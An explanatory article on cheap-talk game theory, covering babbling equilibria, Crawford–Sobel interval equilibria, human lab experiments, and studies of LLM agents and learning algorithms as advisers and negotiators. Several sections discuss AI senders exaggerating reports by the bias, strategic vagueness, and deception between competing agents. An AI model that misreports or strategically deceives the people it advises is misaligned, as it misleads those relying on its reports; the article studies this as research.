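# Cheap talk between competing AI agents: when costless messages should and should not change outcomes

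## What cheap talk is and when a message should matter

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and cannot be verified by the listener. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A job applicant's description of their own abilities is cheap talk, and so is a text message naming a restaurant for the evening. Economists began modeling such messages formally in the early 1980s and have since tested the models' predictions in many laboratory experiments with people. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now increasingly act as agents that advise, bargain and compete on someone's behalf, and much of what they write to one another is cheap talk.

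### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values an outcome, so a player prefers a payoff of 8 to one of 7, whatever the units. A strategy is a player's full plan, including what to do after each message it might receive.

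Suppose that two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, share a project, and each chooses between high and low effort without seeing the other's choice. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey for economists, give the pair these payoffs, with Susan's first:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

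Whatever Roberto does, Susan gains a point by choosing low effort (8 instead of 7, or 6 instead of 5). Roberto's payoffs are the same, so both choose low effort and earn 6, although each would have earned 7 if neither had done so. Economists call this game the prisoner's dilemma. The pair of low-effort choices is its equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and many games have several. Calling an outcome an equilibrium also doesn't predict that people will reach it, since they may not play any equilibrium at all.

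In many games with talk, a sender sends a message, and a receiver sees it and then acts. The sender often knows something the receiver does not. The receiver starts with a prior, which is its beliefs before it sees the message. In equilibrium, it updates those beliefs in a way that is consistent with the sender's actual strategy.

### What makes talk cheap

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". We can see what each property contributes by removing them one at a time, using the example of an employer who wants to know how able a worker is.

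A message that takes money or effort to send is a costly signal. In Michael Spence's classic model, reviewed in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), able workers find education easier than less able ones do. A degree can then reveal ability even if the worker learned nothing useful, because a less able worker would not find the higher wage worth the effort of earning the degree. Saying "I am able" takes everyone the same effort, so the employer cannot infer ability from the claim in the same way.

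A binding commitment changes what the speaker will later want to do. A contractor who signs an agreement to refund the fee if the work runs past Friday has a reason to finish by Friday. One who only says "I'll be done by Friday" has the same incentives as before.

Verifiable evidence limits which claims a sender can make. Sobel's example is a pianist who plays for the receiver. A good performance proves at least that much skill, but a poor one proves little, since the pianist may be holding back. Evidence of this kind can lead senders to reveal everything. If all senders want the receiver to think highly of them, and can prove their quality but cannot lie about it, the best will disclose. The next best must then disclose too, or the receiver will think they are worse than they are, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality. Cheap talk doesn't force disclosure in this way,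 because the worst sender can use the same words as the best.

Farrell and Rabin point out that a costless message has no direct effect on payoffs but may have a large indirect one, because listeners respond to it. A listener who believes something false may do something that also hurts the speaker, and this possibility gives a speaker with no scruples a reason to tell the truth.

### Why babbling is always possible

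Farrell and Rabin's main example is a company, Rayco, that wants to place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco starts out thinking the two equally likely. Sally's payoff comes first:

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally states her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her, her average payoff is 1.5 and Rayco's is 2. Neither can do better by switching strategies, so this is an equilibrium.

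There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. Suppose Rayco disregards whatever Sally says. Based on the prior alone, its best choice is the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally's words now have no effect, so she loses nothing by saying the same thing whatever her ability, or by talking at random. If she does either, her words have no connection with her ability, and Rayco is right to disregard them. Sally's average payoff falls to 0.5 and Rayco's to 1.5, but neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

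As Sobel notes, the argument works in every cheap-talk game, even one where sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. The usual technical remedies don't remove babbling equilibria. In games with costly signals, theorists rule out implausible equilibria by asking what a receiver should infer from a signal that no sender was using. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), explains why this fails when messages are costless: babblers can use every message some of the time, so no message is left unused. Equilibrium theory alone therefore establishes only that talk may matter, not that it will.

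Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd in Sally's case because she and Rayco share a language and she has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Experiments give this view some support, even where players have no shared language. In one study that Blume and colleagues review, six senders and six receivers with common interests had only two meaningless messages, A and B. The receiver's action matched the sender's information 48% of the time in the first round, no better than chance, and 95% of the time by the twentieth. The players could see which messages earlier senders had used and what those senders had known. When the experimenters removed this history, the players had developed far less of a common code by the end.

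### Reporting a fact

Sally's message reports private information, something the sender already knows and the receiver does not. Other messages announce an intention, such as where the speaker will eat or how hard they will work. The difference matters because sending a message cannot change the fact it reports, but may well change what the speaker wants to do next.

Whether a message about private information is credible depends on whether the sender's wishes vary with the truth. Suppose one number in the Rayco example changes, so that a low-ability Sally earns 2 in the demanding job, perhaps because the pay is better and nobody monitors the work closely. She then wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so she would claim high ability either way and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim. Sobel shows this more generally. If every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions in the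 same order, and two messages led to different actions, every sender would choose the message that led to the action they all prefer. The receiver can therefore end up taking only one action, whatever it hears.

In many real cases, the sender's and receiver's interests only partly align. Sally might want Rayco to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, but not so capable that it gives her a job she cannot do. The sender's bias is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that if the bias is small enough, rough statements can remain credible where exact ones cannot.

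Shared interests make a report believable, but they do not always lead the sender to make one. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a version in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her to do that task, and she earns 2. If she keeps quiet, Rayco does best to hire her as a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself, and she earns 3. She reveals everything in one equilibrium, but it holds only if Rayco takes "I won't tell you" as a statement about one task or the other, which Farrell and Rabin consider implausible between two speakers of English. Talk may therefore convey less than incentives permit, even when the players are perfectly rational.

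### Announcing an intention

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a stated intention. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker means to do it.

In their meeting-place game, Susan and Roberto drive separately to dinner in a town with three good eateries and a poor one at the railway station. They each earn 3 if they meet at a good eatery and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, anyone at a good eatery earns 0 and anyone at the station loses 2. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and she then earns 3 by going too and at most 0 by going anywhere else, so the announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because if she secretly meant to eat at Eatery 3, sending Roberto to Eatery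 2 would lose her the 3 points she could have earned by meeting him. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her. Talk also does better here than custom would if the station were the traditional meeting place, since two people unable to speak might both go there and earn only 1 each.

The same tests give the opposite answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Susan promises high effort and asks Roberto for the same. If he believes her and puts in high effort, she earns 8 by breaking her word and 7 by keeping it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, since she wants Roberto to choose high effort whatever she plans to do herself. Even if Roberto believed her, his best reply to high effort would be low effort. Theory therefore predicts that both players will disregard the promise and choose low effort. Farrell and Rabin caution that in experiments with moderate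 stakes, people often behave as if they wanted to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, a preference that the payoffs in the table leave out.

An announcement can also pass one test and fail the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that there is no reason to believe a self-committing promise if the speaker would make it whether or not they meant to keep it. This objection matters most for partners who must act together.

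### Informative, manipulative and ignored messages

These tests concern whether a receiver should believe a message. A separate set of three terms describes how a message affects the receiver. A message is informative if acting on it leaves the receiver better off, on average, than ignoring it would, and manipulative if acting on it leaves the receiver worse off on average. A message is ignored if it does not change what the receiver does.

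These terms are all distinct from truth and falsehood. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also separates lying, deception and damage, which ordinary speech runs together. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, whatever its effect. A message is deceptive if it induces beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A seller who always adds ten to the true figure lies every time, but a buyer who knows this and subtracts ten loses nothing. A receiver who ignores messages cannot be deceived by them. Sobel's standard for damage is stricter than the one for manipulation because it compares a message with the best one the sender could have sent. A vague but true hint may be damaging by that standard and still be informative, if the receiver does better with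 it than without it.

In equilibrium, listening to messages cannot leave the receiver worse off on average, because a receiver who lost by listening could ignore them, though a particular message can still hurt, as when a poker player falls for a bluff. Lasting manipulation therefore requires a receiver who misjudges the sender. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models this case, starting from the Allies' decision to feint at Calais before landing in Normandy in 1944. Because some players in the model have limited strategic understanding, it gives a sensible account of lying with costless messages. In some leading cases, fully rational players exploit those with limited understanding without being fooled themselves.

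To tell the three classes apart, an experimenter has to record what the sender knew or later did, what it said, how the receiver acted, and what the receiver earned. Comparing what the sender knew with what it said shows whether the receiver could have learned anything from the message. For announcements, the simplest measure is the promise-breaking rate, the share of decisions in which an agent's action differs from the one it announced. But a high rate does not establish manipulation, since the receiver may never have believed the promises.

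The experimenter also needs a control in which the same players face the same game without messages. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz ran such a comparison in a market where only the seller knew an asset's quality. As Blume and colleagues recount, allowing sellers to talk led to more trades and a larger total gain than in the silent market. The larger total doesn't show that the messages were informative, because buyers believed inflated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. Comparison with the silent market shows that talk changed behaviour, but the buyers' own earnings are needed to tell whether it helped or hurt them. Players may also act poorly without messages, so it helps to compare the receiver's earnings with the best it could have done on its prior alone.

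Experiments on language models need a further control, because any change in the prompt may shift a model's output. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore replayed the same decisions with the partner's real message, with no message, and with irrelevant dummy text, sometimes labelled as coming from the partner. If dummy text changes a model's decisions as much as a real message does, the message's content is not causing the change.

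Free-form language also makes it harder to measure how much a message reveals. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) scored how much a model's messages revealed about a number it had seen, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The original procedure took the first number in each message at face value, so "Interval 7" became 7 and a message giving the range from 0.51 to 0.74 became 0.51 on the same scale. One model scored 0.17 this way, but the same messages scored 0.54 after the researchers decoded each kind of message separately.

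### Why real players depart from the one-shot prediction

People in cheap-talk experiments tend to over-communicate, meaning that senders reveal more of the truth, or receivers believe more of what they are told, than the most informative equilibrium allows. One explanation is lying aversion, a willingness to give up some payoff to avoid lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Each participant privately saw a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and earned more for reporting a higher one. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could compare a group's reports with the odds. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, taking home about 62 cents when the top payment was $1.

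Raising the stakes 500-fold made little difference. In further experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues found that participants exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true outcome. Their results are consistent with people wanting both to be honest and to seem honest. These tasks had no receiver trying to interpret the report, so they show that lying bothers people but not how far a rival should trust what people say. Still, if someone dislikes lying, their messages are not entirely cheap talk.

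Another explanation still assumes that players are purely selfish, but limits how many steps ahead they think. This is called level-k reasoning. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang applied it to cheap talk, starting from truthful senders and trusting receivers, with each further step a best response to the one before. Suppose the true figure is 5 and the sender wants the receiver to choose 7. A level-0 sender says 5, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects to be believed and says 7. A level-1 receiver expects that exaggeration and takes 7 to mean 5. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to discount the message and says 9. Players make errors when their levels do not match. A level-1 sender can get a level-0 receiver to choose 7, while a level-1 receiver who hears 5 from an honest sender wrongly chooses 3.

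Lying aversion and level-k reasoning can both produce excess truth, so the excess alone does not show what caused it. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wood, who used a statistical model that allowed for both. He estimated that both contributed, and that level-k reasoning had the larger effect.

In repeated play, players develop reputations for reliability based on how their past words compared with their conduct. A lie that helps a player now may lead others to ignore its later messages, so even a selfish speaker can have reason to be truthful if it values later rounds enough. Reputation also requires that listeners can recognise the speaker and remember what it did. People in a laboratory experiment have both abilities, but an LLM agent may have no record of earlier rounds beyond what the experimenter puts in its prompt.

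### Why language models are a doubtful case

Game theorists assume that a player acts to increase its payoff. An LLM agent's payoff is usually only described in its prompt. The model does not receive the money or points, and whether it pursues them depends on how it was trained to respond to such instructions. That training began with human writing, which may have passed on human habits such as over-communication, and continued with feedback that rewarded helpful and honest answers. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models in a game of conquest, describes a tension between the disposition to be a helpful assistant and the demands of competing. It suggests that this tension makes models especially sensitive to their prompts and to other agents' behaviour.

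Hasani Balyani and colleagues offer some evidence of how much the payoff line matters. They had eight models play a biased adviser, and all of them revealed far more than equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference. But when the researchers told them how coarse the equilibrium message should be, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could often produce it. The researchers conclude that the models have the strategic skill but do not use it unless asked. That conclusion is well founded for the reasoning models, but the other models almost never produced the equilibrium message even with the hint, so they may lack the skill.

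A model's choices may also match the theory more closely than its own reasoning would lead them to. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model that recognises it could repeat the standard answer. Lorè and colleagues gave their models the payoffs without the games' usual names, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also observe that neither cheap-talk theory nor experiments with people settle what to expect from LLM agents.

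A firm that sends an LLM agent to negotiate a contract gains or loses money on the result, even if the agent does not. The firm can use the equilibrium as a benchmark to check how much its agent loses by being more candid than a calculating negotiator would be, and by believing the other side.

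## An adviser who wants a higher number than the truth

A consultant has worked out what share of a client's budget a project needs. The client wants to spend exactly that share, but the consultant, whose firm will do the work, would like the client to spend somewhat more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models situations like this, in which the sender's and receiver's interests only partly align. The model predicts exactly how much a sender can credibly reveal at each level of bias, and researchers have since compared people and language models with that prediction.

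### Why exact reports fail

In the simplest version of the model, the true share (the state) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The sender sees the state and sends a message, and the receiver picks an action between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the action and a different target, which is the state plus a bias, b. With b = 0.12 and a true share of 0.50, the client wants to spend 0.50 and the consultant wants the client to spend 0.62. Both know the bias. Because the losses are squared, large errors hurt far more than small ones, so the consultant doesn't want the client to be badly misinformed.

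Exact, honest reports cannot be an equilibrium here. If the client believes whatever number it hears, a consultant who sees 0.50 will say 0.62. If the client learns to subtract 0.12, the consultant will say 0.74. Even if they used a private code with a different message for every state, and the client decoded each message and acted on it, a consultant who saw 0.50 would do better by sending the message for 0.62.

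A coarser report can still be credible. Suppose the receiver only ever responds with one of two actions, a low one and a high one. The sender prefers whichever is closer to its own ideal, so it wants the low action when the state is below some cutoff and the high action when the state is above it. The same reasoning applies with three or more actions. In effect, the sender reports only which interval the state lies in, and Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of their model takes this form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

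The receiver's actions cannot be close together. When the state is at the cut between two messages, the sender is indifferent between the two resulting actions, so its ideal action, the cut plus b, must be halfway between them. The low action is the average of states at or below the cut, so it can be no higher than the cut. The halfway point is therefore at least b above the low action, and the two actions are at least 2b apart. Only a limited number of actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1.

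### How long the intervals are

When all states are equally likely, the receiver's best response to an interval is its midpoint. Take a cut with an interval of length L below it and one of length U above it. The lower action is L/2 below the cut, and the upper action is U/2 above it. A sender at the cut wants an action b above the cut, so it is L/2 + b away from the lower action and U/2 − b away from the upper one. These distances must be equal, because otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would want to switch messages. Setting them equal gives

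U = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The sender always wants a higher action, so the receiver has most reason to doubt high claims. These can only be vague, while low claims can be more precise because they go against the sender's interest.

If there are N intervals and the first has length L₁, the lengths add up to N × L₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The first interval has to have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

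N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four, 0.08 allows three and 0.12 allows two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is left, which is babbling. Any smaller number of intervals also gives an equilibrium. Experimenters usually compare behaviour with the largest number, because no equilibrium can explain a sender who reveals more than that.

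For the consultant with a bias of 0.12, the first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.74. The consultant can credibly say "low" for a share below 0.26 and "high" for anything above it, and the client responds by spending 0.13 or 0.63. A consultant who saw 0.26 would like the client to spend 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions. One who saw 0.20 would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so this consultant says "low" despite wanting the client to spend more than it should. One who saw 0.30 says "high", and the client then overspends by 0.33. The consultant and the client would both have preferred a spend of 0.36 to 0.63, but the consultant has no believable way to ask for it.

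On average, the client's squared error in this equilibrium is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. If the client ignored the consultant and always spent 0.50, the error would be 0.083, so even this crude advice removes more than half of the loss. The consultant's average loss is about 0.050, which is the client's 0.035 plus b². If the client always learned the exact truth, the consultant would lose only b², or 0.014. A biased sender would therefore prefer to commit to honesty before seeing the state, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so, which leaves both sides with larger losses.

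### What people do in the laboratory

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reported the first direct test. States and actions were the whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the experimenters varied how far the two players' preferences diverged. As the model predicts, senders disclosed more when preferences were close, and the receiver's action matched the state less often as preferences diverged. With so few states and actions, it was hard to tell one equilibrium from another. A receiver who learns nothing does equally well choosing 2 or 3. If the receiver breaks the tie by choosing the number just heard, babbling looks the same as full honesty half the time.

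Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, designed a sharper test. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The sender could name one state or several. Players were re-paired at random so that they couldn't build reputations with their partners. The bias was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals the exact state at a bias of 0.5, only whether it is above 3 at 1.2, only whether it is above 1 at 2, and nothing at 4. The correlation between state and action should therefore fall from 1 to 0.87, 0.71 and 0 as the bias rises.

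The correlation did fall as the bias rose, and average earnings were very close to those predicted. But people over-communicated. At a bias of 4, messages should have carried no information, yet states, messages and actions were all positively correlated. When senders said "5", the true state was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and 7 or 9 in 11%. The average state was therefore 3.25, whereas under babbling it would have been 5.

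Level-k reasoning, which starts from truthful senders and trusting receivers, explains this odd pattern well. With a bias of 4, a truthful sender says "5" when the state is 5, and a level-1 sender says "5" when the state is 1. Those two states account for almost three-quarters of the cases. A level-2 sender says "9" even when the state is 1. If everyone reasoned that far, every state would produce the same message, but many people stop earlier, so information still gets through.

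Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their participants to one of these types. The mixture also explains why earnings stayed near equilibrium while individual play did not. When a sender met a receiver of a different level, the gains and losses largely cancelled out across the group. The excess truth-telling persisted when the researchers changed the payoffs and the permitted messages, and participants showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Giving senders only a noisy signal of the state made no noticeable difference, which suggests that receivers were not simply deferring to someone they took for an expert.

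Besides the level-k model, Cai and Wang fitted one in which players correctly anticipate how others behave but make mistakes, with larger losses making a mistake less likely. This model also explained the communication patterns fairly well, so choices alone could not show how people were thinking.

To study how senders reason, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, recorded where senders looked on the screen every four milliseconds. States, messages and actions ran from 1 to 5, the bias was 0, 1 or 2, and people played 45 rounds with changing partners. Every message had the form "The number I received is X", which left little doubt about its literal meaning. When there was a bias, senders reported a 1 in only 8% of 208 rounds. *Pinocchio's Pupil* compares this to a Merrill Lynch analyst who, during the technology-stock boom, never gave an Internet company either of the two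 worst ratings on a five-point scale.

Senders looked at their own payoffs more than the receiver's, and they concentrated on the payoffs for the true state. Where they looked also fitted their level-k types. Senders whose messages classified them as truthful tended to look at the payoff from an action equal to the state, and those one level up looked at the payoff from an action equal to the state plus the bias. This is better evidence for level-k reasoning than messages alone, because a sender who was merely reluctant to lie would have no obvious reason to look at the payoffs in this pattern.

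Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. Wang and colleagues note that guilt or mental effort could explain this, and they favour effort because of the gaze patterns. They could predict the true state from a sender's message and eye movements about twice as often as equilibrium implies. Receivers with those predictions would have earned 16–21% more.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the eye-tracking team's game in Taiwan and found over-communication similar to that of the American participants. But over-communication may not last in every setting. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders advised one receiver, who did not know what either sender wanted. The senders over-communicated by exaggerating consistently, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

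*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of this research. Experiments support the prediction that people transmit less information as their preferences diverge, but offer little or no support for the prediction that they report intervals. Senders instead tend to add something to the true number.

### Eight language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the game with states from 0 to 1. Each prompt gave the state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rules, and asked for one short message. The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording. They registered a plan for four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and later added four reasoning models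 (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). They collected 39,569 messages in total.

The table shows how much the models revealed, from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation). The figures are averages over prompts that were neutral, stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff. They leave out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
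|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less as the bias rose, but at a bias of 0.12 they still revealed about 4.5 times as much as the best equilibrium allows. Most of their messages were just a number, typically the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly.

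The models had no live receiver. The researchers fitted a statistical program, which they call a decoder, to the recorded messages and states, and treated its estimate of the state as the receiver's action. A decoder fitted to a sender that always adds 0.12 will subtract 0.12. The simulated receiver therefore ended up close to the truth, and the sender gained almost nothing by exaggerating.

In another condition, the prompt described the equilibrium as a set of ordered intervals and gave the correct number of them. The models still had to find the boundaries between them, which are not obvious. At a bias of 0.04, for example, the four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost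 never did.

A model might find the right intervals by working out the equilibrium or by applying a memorised formula to whatever number of intervals it is given. To tell these apart, the researchers ran a control that gave the models a number two too high. No equilibrium with that many intervals exists at any of the biases, because the first interval would need a negative length. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% of messages at the smallest bias and in about a third at the two largest. No other model did so in more than 2% of messages at any bias. GPT-5.5 usually accepted the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

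This control gives some evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash can check an instruction against the game, although it usually didn't. For GPT-5.5, the researchers accept that the results fit either explanation. The formula for the cuts is standard and probably appears in the training data, so even the successes may be partly due to recall.

The paper nearly reported the opposite result because its planned decoder misread messages about intervals. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven-interval equilibrium correct to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the planned analysis classed it as a sender that used only two intervals. The formula for counting intervals also penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never return more than two.

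The planned analysis was consistent with itself, so no internal check exposed the mistake. The researchers caught it by extracting each stated interval from the raw text, comparing its ends with the correct cuts, and checking whether the true state lay inside it. This count doesn't depend on any fitted decoder, and it is the study's strongest evidence that the two groups of models differ. The choice of decoder matters for plain numbers too. A decoder that relied only on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, could not recover the value of a number such as 0.0592, and it classed almost complete revelation as close to babbling.

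### Would vagueness have paid?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have a strategic skill they leave unused, but add that playing the equilibrium would not have helped the models. Giving a model the correct number of intervals increased its loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Against the study's decoder, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 on average if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it reports only which of the two equilibrium intervals contains the true value.

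The problem extends beyond this comparison, because a well-fitted decoder is right on average after every message, whatever strategy the sender uses. The sender's average loss is therefore b² plus the receiver's, so the sender does best by minimizing the receiver's loss. Under this scoring, no strategy can beat full revelation. The decoder in effect gives the sender the binding commitment to honesty that cheap talk lacks. The researchers say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

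However, the models did not know that they faced a decoder. The neutral prompt said only that a receiver would choose an action after reading the message, not whether the receiver knew the bias. A selfish sender who expected the receiver to believe its number would add exactly the bias to the true state, because the receiver would then choose the sender's ideal action. Level-1 senders in the human experiments do the same. A candid adviser might also send that number, as a recommendation. When a model sees 0.50 and writes "0.62", we can't tell from the message whether it is misreporting the state or naming the action it would like.

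The score for information revealed cannot distinguish between these readings, because any message that a receiver could decode raises it. A high score is therefore weak evidence of honesty, though it does show that the messages were useful. If a sender always added 0.12 and the receiver took the reports at face value, the average squared error would be about 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium and 0.083 if the receiver ignored the adviser. A receiver who corrected for the exaggeration would do better still.

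A more telling experiment would let the AI models learn how the receiver responds. In Crawford and Sobel's theory, a sender is vague because the receiver will not believe anything more exact. An experimenter could pair an AI sender with a receiver that subtracts the bias, show the sender the results, and play again. If the sender kept writing "0.62", the receiver could work out the truth, but a move to "0.74" to offset the subtraction would start the escalation that leaves the receiver unable to trust exact reports.

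### Learners trained inside the game

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, studied senders that do receive such feedback. They had two simple programs, a sender and a receiver, play the game against each other using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. The game had six states, six messages and eleven actions. The messages had no meaning at the start, and the programs kept only running estimates of what each choice had earned in earlier rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and a pair's behaviour typically stabilised within a million rounds.

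Most pairs reached an equilibrium, and the rest came close. With biases between 0.1 and 0.3, where equilibrium allows only partial communication, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Exact reporting is an equilibrium in this six-state version until the bias reaches about 0.1, but below that level the learners often revealed less than they could have, and they reported exactly only when the bias was almost zero. Unlike people and the eight language models, the learners rarely over-communicated.

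Unlike the language models, these learners received payoffs that depended on every message they sent, and they started with no language in which "0.5" already means one half. Either difference could matter, and the comparison can't show which is responsible. It does show that a very simple sender can learn to be as vague as the theory predicts, so limited ability alone doesn't explain the language models' precision.

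Feedback does not always lead to the predicted vagueness, though. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a learning sender whose receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and best responds to it. With no bias, the sender always escaped from babbling. In simulations with 21 states, it gained at least 98%, but never all, of the possible benefit from communication. They proved that a sender with a bias above a small threshold cannot settle on any of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria, so its language has to keep changing.

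In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or a few vague messages for the highest states. Below a cutoff, it gave almost every state its own message, but the meanings kept shifting. A sender in one state would learn to use the message of the state above it, and the receiver would adjust at once. As senders moved up, the lowest message fell out of use. The receiver then heard it only when the sender was experimenting at random, so it treated the message as uninformative and chose an action near the middle. Senders in middle states preferred that action and started using the message, and the cycle continued. At any moment, the messages revealed more than the best equilibrium allows, and both sides got higher payoffs than in that equilibrium.

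Over-communication can therefore arise even when the sender has no dislike of lying and the receiver is not too trusting. Calvano and colleagues attribute the instability to the sender's continued experiments, which prevent the receiver from ever interpreting a message exactly as a fixed equilibrium requires. Condorelli and Furlan phased out such experiments, and their receiver also had to learn. Either difference could explain why their pairs settled into stable behavior.

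Calvano and colleagues suggest that a company such as Airbnb, which advises hosts on prices, could gain by letting a learning algorithm give the advice, even if the company could calculate the best equilibrium for itself. This depends on hosts keeping up with the algorithm's changing language. The researchers conjecture that if receivers adapt more slowly than the sender, the sender will overcorrect for habits that have already changed, and communication may collapse into babbling.

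## A recommender paid to steer the listener wrong

The consultant with a bias of 0.12 wanted the client to spend somewhat too much, but not to be badly misinformed. A broker who earns a bonus for selling a bad fund, by contrast, gains exactly when the customer chooses badly. When interests are opposed in this way, even rough "low" and "high" reports like the consultant's lose their credibility.

### Why no message can be informative

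Suppose one of two options, A and B, is good for the receiver and the other is bad, and only the sender knows which. The receiver thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. If the receiver picks the good option, it earns 5 and the sender earns 1. If it picks the bad one, it earns 1 and the sender earns 5. Both players know all this.

Let p be the chance that the sender says "A is good" when A is good, and q the chance that it says so when B is good. A receiver who hears "A is good" should put the probability that A is good at p/(p + q).

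If p is larger than q, that probability is above one half, so the receiver picks A after hearing "A is good" and B after hearing "B is good". But then a sender who knows that A is good earns 1 by saying so and 5 by saying the opposite. It would never say "A is good", so p would be 0 and could not be larger than q.

If p is smaller than q, the receiver does the opposite of what it hears. A sender who knows that A is good then earns 5 by telling the truth, so it always does. That makes p equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So p must equal q, and the receiver learns nothing because the probability is one half after either message.

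The same result follows more quickly from the payoffs, which always add up to 6. The receiver can secure an average of 3 by ignoring the sender, and the sender can do the same by babbling, so neither can earn more than 3 in equilibrium. Half of the messages will be true, since their share is ½p + ½(1 − q).

### Lying and trust in the laboratory

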